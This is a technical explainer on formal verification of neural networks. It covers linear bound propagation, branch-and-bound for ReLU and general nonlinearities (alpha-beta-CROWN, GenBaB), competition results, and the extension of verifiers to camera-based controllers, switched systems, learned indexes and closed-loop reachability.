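# Verifying vision controllers, switched systems and simple programs with neural-network verifiers

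## Neural-network verification and the three extensions asked of it

Neural-network verification means proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. Testing cannot establish this, because even a small region holds far more inputs than anyone can try. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. A property of ACAS Xu sets a range for each number and restricts the advice the network may give for inputs within those ranges.

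Neural-network verification developed around networks built from weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. But a network that steers an aircraft or a car is part of a larger system, in which a camera supplies the network's input, physical laws determine the motion its output produces, and ordinary software may decide which network runs. A proof that the whole system is safe has to cover these parts as well. Whether existing tools can do so depends on how they work, which a network with two neurons can illustrate.

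### The verification problem

Let C be the region of allowed inputs, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, combine the network and the property in a single function h, and the task is then to prove that

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

For an image classifier, C may contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε, and h is the smallest margin by which the correct class outscores any other class. More complicated properties take the same form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a minimum can express "and", a maximum can express "or", and a few extra layers at the end of the network can compute both. The verifier then only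 has to find the sign of the smallest value of h over C. An input in C for which h is zero or negative is a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if the property holds for the given model whenever the verifier answers "verified". It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so in practice sound tools are compared by how much they can decide within a time limit. Incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on h that may lie below the true minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one leaves the question open.

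The soundness proofs also assume exact real numbers, but the programs round, so their guarantees differ slightly from the proven ones. LeCates and Wu (2026) state in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the guarantees of their tool, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

### Intervals and lines

Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

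with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the property is that y stays below 2.5. Then h = 2.5 − y. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds, but a verifier has to establish this without trying every input.

The method that needs the least computation carries an interval through the network one operation at a time. Both sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, range from −2 to 2. The ReLU turns this range into 0 to 2, and adding two such ranges gives 0 to 4. The upper bound on y is therefore 4, which gives h ≥ −1.5, too weak to prove the property. The bound is valid but loose, because y could reach 4 only if both sums equalled 2, which requires x₂ to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each neuron and ignores that both depend on the same x₂.

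Straight lines preserve that dependence. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is zero or less, it returns 0. Either way the function is already linear. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and two lines enclose the ReLU over the range:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Such a pair of enclosing functions is a relaxation. In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

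y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5.

In a deeper network the verifier makes the same substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It starts with h as a weighted sum of the last layer's values and replaces each ReLU by one of its two lines. To obtain a lower bound on h, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. In the example both ReLUs enter h with coefficient −1, which is why only the upper lines appeared. Weighted sums need no relaxation, since the verifier can substitute them exactly. At the end it holds an inequality of the form h(x) ≥ a·x + c. The minimum of the right-hand side over a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε is

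a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … ).

For the two-neuron network, the inequality is h ≥ 0.5 − x₁, and the minimum is −0.5. The procedure needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It can compute them with interval arithmetic, or get tighter bounds by treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the same backward pass.

This method is called linear bound propagation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version named CROWN, which bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The backward pass works for any nonlinear operation that can be bounded by two lines, not just ReLU, and the 2018 paper supplied such lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Later work extended the method from layered networks to any computation graph, meaning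 any calculation written as a network of elementary operations that each take their input from earlier ones. The extensions to cameras, physics and programs all build on this generality.

### Splitting neurons

When the linear bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. For a ReLU network, the natural place to split is at zero, where an unstable neuron changes from one linear piece to the other.

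In the example, the verifier can begin by splitting on the neuron x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is zero, and the upper line of the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This is below 2.5, so the property holds in this case. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This is above 2.5, so the verifier must also split on x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. Where it is negative, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The property therefore holds with a margin of 0.5, and the bound of 2 is exact because y equals 2 at x₁ = 1. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but three cases were enough because the relaxation proved the property in one case without a second split, and avoiding splits in this way makes the method practical on large networks.

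The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after two sets of adjustable numbers that tighten the bounds further. The first set contains the slopes α of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes separately for each unstable neuron by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time without affecting soundness. In the example, changing the slopes from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound on y from −2 to 0, which is the exact minimum.

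Splitting creates conditions such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which plain bound propagation cannot use when it takes a minimum over the whole box. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses them by multiplying the left side of each condition by a non-negative number β and subtracting the result from the expression being minimized. Again, any permitted β gives a valid lower bound. Where both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ and the box alone gives a lower bound of −2. Subtracting (x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ − x₂), each with β = 1, raises it to 0.

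Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and no relaxation error remains. Branch-and-bound on ReLU neurons is therefore complete, provided the bounding step accounts for the split conditions. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that this guarantee holds only for piecewise-linear functions. A sine remains curved however often the verifier splits its range, although GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, can still tighten its bounds by splitting it.

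In the worst case, every known complete method takes time exponential in the number of unstable neurons. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 10⁹⁰ if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are unstable. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so an algorithm that ran in polynomial time on every network would prove that P = NP. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017 with gaps in the proof. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired them and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, a verifier can solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every combination and solving a linear program for each.

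### Where the tools stand

Worst-case hardness is a poor predictor of how hard typical cases are. The best evidence on typical cases comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The table shows the four leading tools and, for comparison, a deliberately simple one.

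| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. It had also won the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Such processors suit the method well, since a GPU can bound tens of thousands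 of cases at the same time.

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tries CROWN and optimised slopes, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference arises because it counted as a participant in only 17 of the benchmarks. Even so, finding violations now seems fairly easy on these problems, and most of the remaining effort seems to go into proofs.

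The column of incorrect answers can miss false "verified" results. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the property. They therefore detect a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. For this reason, the competition includes instances with known answers. One benchmark translates random logic formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where the usual searches tend to miss them. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

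Scale still limits neural-network verifiers. For a new benchmark in 2026, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier ran out of time on about 5% of properties overall and 14% for the worst classifier. The images are small, and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 to 8/255 of its range.

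### Three systems that are more than a ReLU network

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as a general bounding engine for functions written as computation graphs. On this view, h can include the equations of motion of the machine being steered, as well as the controller and the condition to prove, as long as the verifier can bound every operation in the graph.

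The competition benchmarks use two methods to add a component from outside the network to the graph. A benchmark for networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid appends the physical constraints as further layers. This represents the constraints exactly, but they include sines and cosines, which the verifier then has to bound. A benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, instead uses a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinear operations. This makes verification easier, but the resulting proof is about the approximation, and how well it carries over to the drone has to be established separately.

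A vision controller, whose input is a camera image instead of a list of measurements, makes this difficulty worse. The competition's example is a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Safety depends on the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, but the network receives only pixels. A region C made of small changes to one photograph would be of little use because it would mostly contain images that no camera would take and would leave out the view from a metre further left. The verifier needs the map from the aircraft's state to the image, including perspective and lighting, which a ReLU controller does not contain. It also needs a model of the aircraft's motion, because each steering command changes the next image and a proof over many steps has to follow the reachable set, meaning all the states the aircraft could be in at each moment.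 In the benchmark, a learned image generator replaces the camera. Its four inputs are the two state quantities and two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings.

A switched system follows one of several laws of motion, called modes, and changes between them. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues model a car's navigation this way, dividing the track into segments that each correspond to a mode, such as going straight or turning. The condition for changing mode is called a guard, for instance a threshold on the distance to the next corner. The laws on either side of a guard need not agree there. A car just before the threshold may hold its wheels straight, while a car a centimetre further on turns them. A ReLU also follows one of two laws, depending on the sign of its input, but its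 two pieces meet at zero. ReLU networks are therefore continuous and cannot reproduce such a jump exactly. A switched system also has to carry its current mode from one step to the next, as a discrete label alongside the continuous state.

The simple program is a learned index, which replaces a database's usual search structure with networks that predict where a record is stored. In the original design the networks form a tree, and the first network's prediction selects the second-stage network that handles the request. This selection is a lookup with a computed address, which a plain ReLU network does not contain. Other programs add loops whose number of repetitions depends on the data. The proposers of the competition's learned-index benchmark, who include the developers of α,β-CROWN, describe this "switch" as inconvenient or unsupported for verification. They trained one larger network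 to replace the whole tree, and in the benchmark verifiers are used to prove properties of that network rather than of the branching program.

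## What a nonlinear component must supply: linear bounds and a way to split

Linear bound propagation works backwards through a computation graph and replaces each nonlinear operation with a straight line, or with a plane if the operation has two inputs. The procedure is the same whether the operation belongs to a neural network, an equation of motion or a camera. The graph can include any operation for which someone can supply linear lower and upper bounds over any box of inputs, and a way to split the box that tightens the bounds on each part.

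The absolute value is easy to bound and split. Suppose the input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the line αx lies below |x| for any α between −1 and 1. The line through the two end points of the graph lies above |x|. Splitting at zero makes the function exactly linear on each side, −x for negative inputs and x for positive ones. Sines and products are harder because they stay curved after any split.

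### Which functions qualify

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of the test in *Abstract Rendering*, a paper on bounding the images that a camera can produce. They call a function f linearly over-approximable if, for every compact set B of inputs (for instance a box including its edges) and every tolerance ε > 0, there are piecewise linear functions ℓ and u such that

ℓ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) and u(x) − ℓ(x) < ε for every x in B.

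Every continuous function meets this definition. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, which means that for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that f changes by less than ε between any two points closer together than δ. If we split B into cells less than δ across, we can use the smallest and largest values of f on each cell as the lower and upper bounds there. These bounds are constant, hence linear, and differ by less than ε.

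The definition allows many pieces, but bound propagation uses only one line or plane per side at a time. Branch-and-bound supplies the pieces by splitting the problem into cases, each with its own bounds. Continuity therefore guarantees that enough splitting will make the bounds arbitrarily tight. This may require too much computation, because halving the cells in each of n directions multiplies their number by 2ⁿ. Li and colleagues say that finding accurate bounds over larger regions remains a significant challenge, and most of the work of supporting a new operation goes into finding such bounds.

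Compactness matters for functions that grow without limit. On the positive numbers, 1/x has linear upper and lower bounds only over boxes that stay away from zero. Since 1/x is convex there, the chord between the end points lies above it and every tangent lies below. On the range from 1 to 2, for example, the chord is 1.5 − 0.5x and the tangent at 1.5 is 4/3 − 4x/9. Chords and tangents bound the exponential function in the same way.

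A discontinuous function can also qualify. A step function, for example, is constant on each side of its jump, so splitting there makes its linear bounds exact. Of the thirteen operations that Li and colleagues needed for rendering, only matrix inversion and sorting did not qualify.

### Bounds for a sine

A sine alternates between bending downward, as it does from 0 to π, and bending upward, as it does from π to 2π. If the curve bends downward throughout a range from l to u, the chord is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. The roles reverse if it bends upward throughout. Because the second derivative of a sine never exceeds 1 in size, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint are at most w²/8 apart across the range, where w = u − l. Halving the range cuts this limit to a quarter.

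A range such as −1.5 to 1.5 is harder, because the curve bends upward on the left of zero and downward on the right. The chord crosses the curve and bounds it on neither side. A lower bound can instead come from a tangent that touches the curve at some point t on the left. Such a tangent stays below the sine on the left half. It also stays below on the right half if it passes under the right-hand end point:

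sin t + (u − t) cos t ≤ sin u.

This condition is enough because the sine minus the line bends downward on the right half, so it cannot fall below zero there if it is at least zero at both ends. The steepest permitted tangent passes through the curve's right end point. The verifier finds this tangent by binary search, which here gives t ≈ −0.73 and a lower bound of about 0.746x − 0.123. By symmetry, 0.746x + 0.123 is an upper bound.

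Every tangent that touches between −1.5 and −0.73 is a valid lower bound. The point of contact is therefore adjustable, like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line, and Shi and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to tune it by gradient ascent. On a range that covers several waves, the horizontal lines at −1 and 1 are always valid, and the verifier can tilt them within limits that it finds by the same kind of search.

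### Bounds for a product

Products occur throughout physics, for instance when speed times the cosine of the heading gives a vehicle's velocity along one axis. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all zero or more, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out four such products gives four planes:

| Starting inequality | Resulting bound on xy |
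|---|---|
| (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ cx + ay − ac |
| (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ dx + by − bd |
| (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ dx + ay − ad |
| (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ cx + by − bc |

These are the McCormick planes, two below the product and two above it. The left-hand column also gives the error of each plane. The first plane, for example, lies below xy by exactly (x − a)(y − c).

To see how large the error can get, let W = (b − a)(d − c) be the product of the two widths, and let s and t measure how far x and y have moved across their ranges, from 0 to 1. The two lower planes then err by stW and (1 − s)(1 − t)W. The smaller of two numbers is at most their geometric mean, which here is

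√(s(1 − s)) · √(t(1 − t)) · W.

Each square root is at most 1/2, so the better of the two lower planes is never more than W/4 below the product. The gap equals W/4 at the centre of the box. The same argument covers the upper planes. Since each width appears once as a factor in W, halving the range of x halves the maximum error even if the range of y stays the same.

The figure of a quarter assumes that the verifier can use both planes on a side together. Linear bound propagation keeps only one plane per side, and a single McCormick plane is off by W at the far corner of the box. Shi and colleagues therefore let the verifier blend the two planes with weights α and 1 − α. An equal blend is off by at most W/2. All blends have the same average error over the box, W/4, so none is tightest in general, and the verifier tunes α to tighten the final bound. Halving one range also halves all of these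 errors.

### When operations share an input

Tight bounds on each operation can still combine into a loose bound on the result. Sums and differences can avoid this because shared terms cancel during substitution, as x₂ did in the two-neuron network. Linear bounds likewise give exactly 0 for x − x.

The product x(1 − x) is harder. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the graph computes y = 1 − x and then the product xy. The two upper McCormick planes are then x and 1 − x. Each reaches 1 somewhere in the range, and their average is the constant 1/2, while the true maximum is 1/4. The bounds are loose because the planes have to hold for every pair (x, y) in the unit square, including x = y = 1, even though only pairs that sum to 1 can occur.

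There are two ways to recover the lost precision. One is to treat x(1 − x) as a single operation. Its graph bends downward, so its tangent at x = 1/2 gives the exact bound of 1/4. The other is to split the range at x = 1/2. On the lower half, y lies between 1/2 and 1, and the last plane in the table becomes 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) − 0.25, which is 1/4 for every x. One split is enough here because it falls at the maximum.

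The same loss occurs in functions that real networks use. Paulsen and Wang (2022) demonstrate it in *LinSyn* with swish, which multiplies x by a sigmoid of x, for x between −1.5 and 5.5. The library auto_LiRPA, on which α,β-CROWN builds, first bounds the sigmoid from above by 0.22x + 0.51. It then substitutes this bound into a McCormick plane in which the sigmoid has the coefficient −1.5, which gives −0.15x − 0.495 as a lower bound on swish. At x = 5.5 this bound is −1.32, while swish is about 5.48. Bounding swish as a whole, with a tangent near x = 1, gives the lower bound 0.93x − 0.2, which is valid over the entire range and errs by at most about 1.3.

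Bounding whole functions requires deriving and proving new bounds for each one. Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn automates this. It samples the function, fits a candidate plane by linear programming, and uses local search to shift the plane until it appears to lie entirely above or below the function. The SMT solver dReal then checks the result over the whole box. This usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds, and Paulsen and Wang found that the final output bounds were often two to five times tighter than those of auto_LiRPA. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses language models to write the bounds, guided by a cost function. For functions that already had hand-written bounds, the generated ones were equally precise. The models needed both the cost function and a separate validation step to produce a varied set of sound bounds.

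Bounding the parts of a function separately can give a tighter result than bounding the function as a whole. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares the two approaches on a vehicle whose motion involves speed times the cosine of the heading. At the time step examined, bounding the cosine and the product separately gave a reachable set 3.3 times smaller than a coarser enclosure of the whole term did, but took seven times as long. Speed and heading are different variables, so separate bounds in this term do not become looser by ignoring a shared input.

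### Where GenBaB splits

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, extends branch-and-bound from ReLUs to any operation with linear bounds. It can split the range [l, u] of any neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation into [l, p] and [p, u]. It splits the neuron instead of the operation because several operations may use the same value. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, one internal value goes into both a tanh and a multiplication, so a single split tightens the bounds on both.

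The bounding step works as it does for ReLU networks, with the multipliers β for the split conditions, but the split point needs more thought. For a ReLU, p is always zero. A sine or a product has no such obvious choice, and the middle of the range can be a poor one. GenBaB measures the quality of a split point by the area left between the upper and lower lines on the two parts:

P(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dx.

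Here upper₁ and lower₁ bound the function from l to p, and upper₂ and lower₂ bound it from p to u. The best split point minimises P. For a ReLU between −1 and 3, the area before any split is 2 if the lower line is x. Splitting in the middle, at 1, leaves an area of 1, and splitting at 0 leaves none, so minimising P gives the usual split point for a ReLU. For an exponential between 0 and 2, with chords above and midpoint tangents below, splitting in the middle leaves an area of about 0.78. The best point, near 1.16, is closer to the steep end and leaves about 0.72. For an operation with two inputs, the formula becomes a double integral. For a neuron that feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas.

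Minimising P during verification for every split would slow the verifier down, so GenBaB does it in advance. It goes through all ranges with end points between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01 for functions of one input and 0.1 for functions of two, and stores the best split point for each. During verification it uses the split point of the nearest stored range, or splits in the middle if the table has no valid entry. The table takes up 4 MB for functions of one input and 800 MB for products. GenBaB builds it once per network, which took one to two minutes for networks with a single kind of activation function and about twelve minutes for LSTMs and transformers. A poor entry can slow verification but cannot make a proof wrong, because the two parts cover the whole range wherever the split falls.

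### Which neuron GenBaB splits

The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split, often from among hundreds. Ideally, it would try every split, compute the resulting bound on h in full, and keep the best, but this would take far too long. GenBaB instead estimates the bounds with a heuristic called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS).

Splitting the range of a candidate neuron with value z changes only the bounding lines of the operations that directly use z. The verifier recomputes the bound for these operations and reuses stored results for everything after them, which gives an inequality of the form h ≥ A·z + c. It then replaces z with a linear function of the network's input, using the lower linear bound on z if A is positive and the upper one if A is negative. It already has both bounds from computing l and u, so it doesn't have to continue backwards through all the earlier layers,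 as ordinary bound propagation would. The minimum of the resulting linear function over the input box is the score for that part of the split.

An older heuristic for ReLU networks, BaBSR, stops the propagation early and drops the remaining linear term. This makes it faster but less accurate.

### What splitting adds in practice

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. They removed every property that plain CROWN could prove or a gradient-based attack could disprove, and kept at most 100 of the rest per network, so the results are success rates on hard cases. Each property had a five-minute limit. The table compares α,β-CROWN without splitting to GenBaB. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons.

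| Network | Properties | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4×500 | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| GeLU, 4×100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4×500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |
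| Power flow (ACOPF) | 22 | 16 | 22 |

Among the networks with a single kind of activation function, the small sine network improved most, from 4% to 60% of properties proved. When Shi and colleagues split every range in the middle and chose neurons with a generalised version of BaBSR, they proved only 9 of the 100 properties. Replacing BaBSR with BBPS raised the number to 56, and the table of split points added the last four. The table helped more on the small GeLU network, where it raised the number from 74 to 82. But on the widest GeLU network, BBPS lowered the number from 39 to 36, and the table only brought it back to 39.

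The transformer results are weaker evidence for splitting curved functions than the results on networks without ReLUs. The transformers also contain ReLUs, and when Shi and colleagues split only those, they proved 47 properties on the first transformer in the table and 55 on the second. When they also split the products, divisions and exponentials, they proved two more on the first and one more on the second. On the networks without ReLUs, the gains from splitting are large for small networks and shrink as the layers get wider. For the sine networks, the number of properties proved fell from 60 to 35 and then to 22 as the layers grew from 100 to 200 and then 500 neurons.

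On two networks for handwritten digits, GenBaB proved nothing beyond what α,β-CROWN proved without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because the networks had not been trained for robustness. Transformers also have to be small. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the two in the 2025 competition had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. They also used batch normalisation instead of the layer normalisation that is standard in transformers.

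The power-flow benchmark is the closest of these tests to verifying a whole system. A network receives the electricity demand at points across a grid and predicts how the grid's generators should run. Further operations in the same graph use sines, products and squares to calculate how far this plan violates physical and engineering limits. Power in must equal power out at every node, no line may carry too much, and generators and voltages must stay within their ranges. The verifier has to prove that no violation exceeds a set tolerance for any demand within a given range.

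GenBaB was the first method to handle this benchmark. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Splitting only the ReLUs again did nearly as well, proving 21. Bounds without any splitting already proved 16, so the main achievement was being able to include the grid equations in the graph at all. The benchmark's proposers point out that the ranges of demand do not exactly match physical laws, so the proofs are better evidence of what the method can do than of how a real grid behaves.

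### Why completeness weakens

Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks because splitting at zero removes all relaxation error. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that completeness also requires the bounding step to detect split conditions that no input can satisfy. For a sine over a range of width w, the largest possible gap is w²/8. Halving the range divides that maximum by four, but the gap never reaches zero.

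Whether the verifier still finishes depends on the margin, the smallest value of h over the region C. If the margin is 0.01, the verifier can keep splitting until the error in every case is below 0.01, which makes every lower bound positive. For continuous operations, cutting the input box finely enough always achieves this. If the margin is exactly zero, splitting may go on forever. The lower bound in the case that contains the minimum approaches zero but never exceeds it, and a search for counterexamples would have to hit the minimum exactly.

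The functions sin x and cos(x − π/2) are equal, so their difference is always 0, but a verifier that bounds them separately does not use this fact. For x between 0 and 3, it gets an upper bound on the difference by subtracting the chord of one function from the tangent of the other. On a piece of width w, this bound can be as large as w²/8. Eleven equal pieces are therefore enough to prove that the difference stays below 0.01, while proving that it stays below 0.0001 takes 107. The verifier can never prove in this way that the difference is at most 0. With n inputs to split instead of one, a margin 100 times smaller can require up to 10ⁿ times as many pieces.

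Tool developers describe their guarantees accordingly. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, claims completeness only for ReLU networks.

Nobody has found an algorithm that avoids the need for a margin, though one might exist. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an exact decision method for networks with sigmoid and tanh functions exists if and only if one exists for statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether the second method exists, and the question has been open since the 1950s. No algorithm can decide every such statement if sines and the constants π and log 2 are also allowed. That result relies on using the evenly spaced zeros of sine over the whole number line to encode the integers, so it does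 not directly settle verification over a bounded box.

Isac and colleagues describe a version of the problem without this difficulty, in which the verifier may report a possible violation whenever the output comes within ε of the limit. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

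## Physical dynamics and controller together, step by step in time

A controller acts repeatedly on its plant, the physical system it controls. Each action changes the plant's state, which determines the next action. A verifier can bound one step of this closed loop using the relaxations for sines and products described above. But the bounds on one step become the inputs to the next, so errors can grow over time even if each step's bounds are tight.

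### Reach and avoid properties

Akinwande and colleagues write one time step of a closed loop as

next(x) = x + δ(F(x) + B·u(x) + e).

Here x is the list of state variables, F gives their rates of change without control, u is the network controller, and B determines which variables the control acts on. The disturbance e can take any value within given limits, and δ is the step length. One example is a unicycle model of a car, whose state is two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. The positions change at the rates speed × cos(heading) and speed × sin(heading), and the network sets how fast the heading and speed change.

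The reachable set X₁ contains every state the system can reach in one step from a set X₀ of starting states, X₂ contains every state it can reach in two steps, and so on. An avoid property requires that none of these sets contain an unsafe state before the time limit. A reach property requires that every run enter a goal region at some step. Verifiers compute larger sets that contain the reachable sets. If none of the larger sets contains an unsafe state, the avoid property holds. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal region, the reach property holds. The reach check is stricter than the property, because different runs may enter the goal region at different steps. If either check fails, the corresponding property may still hold.

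The time limit is essential. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a closed loop ever reaches a given target, even if the controller has one hidden layer and integer weights and there is only one starting state. If the number of steps is fixed, one could answer the question by running such a system from that state. Proofs for unlimited time rely on other tools, such as Lyapunov and barrier functions.

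### Boxes that grow when the true set does not

The simplest set to carry from one step to the next is a box. Suppose the plant turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin in every step:

x′ = (x − y)/√2, y′ = (x + y)/√2.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through this case for a square of width 0.1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. A verifier that keeps only this box adds four corners that no run can reach, then rotates them too in the next step. After two steps the true square is upright again with width 0.1, but the box has width 0.2. After eight steps the square is back where it began, and the box has width 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6, which is 16 times too wide. Since the motion is linear and the verifier computes the smallest possible box from the previous one at every step, all of the error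 comes from replacing a tilted square with an upright one.

This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can make bounds useless even for a system that settles down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a signal filter. Each new value is 1.8 times the last value minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small input. The true values settle near 14. With interval arithmetic, the width of the range grows from 0.1 to 117 after ten steps and to about 10³³ after a hundred. Subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths follow the same rule with a plus sign instead of a minus. They more than double at each step, while the true deviations shrink by about 5%.

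Lohner's method, one of several remedies, describes the set in a coordinate frame that turns with it. This stops the growth completely in the rotation example, where *Covers for Initial Value Problem* needed 85 small boxes to cover the square to within 0.02, both at the start and after each of the eight turns. A turning frame does not help if the set bends. If x stays fixed and y grows at the rate x², a straight segment from x = −1 to x = 1 becomes a parabola after one second. Covering the parabola to within 0.1 took 2,389 boxes, and covering it to within 0.02 took 46,421.

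Another remedy is to bound several steps at once. Revol tests a version that multiplies out k steps of the filter algebraically before using intervals, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. For this filter, k = 10 is enough to keep the interval widths bounded.

### One step at a time or the whole horizon at once

The same choice applies to neural-network verifiers. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues describes the stepwise method, in which the verifier treats the function "next" as a computation graph, bounds each state variable over the current box, and uses these bounds as the next box. Akinwande and colleagues call this concrete reachability. It discards all relationships between state variables and between time steps.

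The alternative is symbolic reachability, in which the verifier unrolls the loop. It copies the graph of one step once per time step, connects the copies, and treats the final state as a function of the starting state and the disturbances. Linear bound propagation then substitutes backwards through the whole chain. In the rotation example, x₈ = (x₇ − y₇)/√2 becomes −y₆ after one more substitution, then −x₄, and finally x₀. The unwanted terms cancel, as x₂ did in the two-neuron network, so the bounds give the exact width, 0.1.

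Unrolling still requires boxes if the plant or the controller is nonlinear, because each relaxation in the chain holds over a stated range, and the verifier has to get these ranges from a stepwise pass. If the boxes grow large during that pass, the relaxations at later steps are loose. The graph also gets longer with every step.

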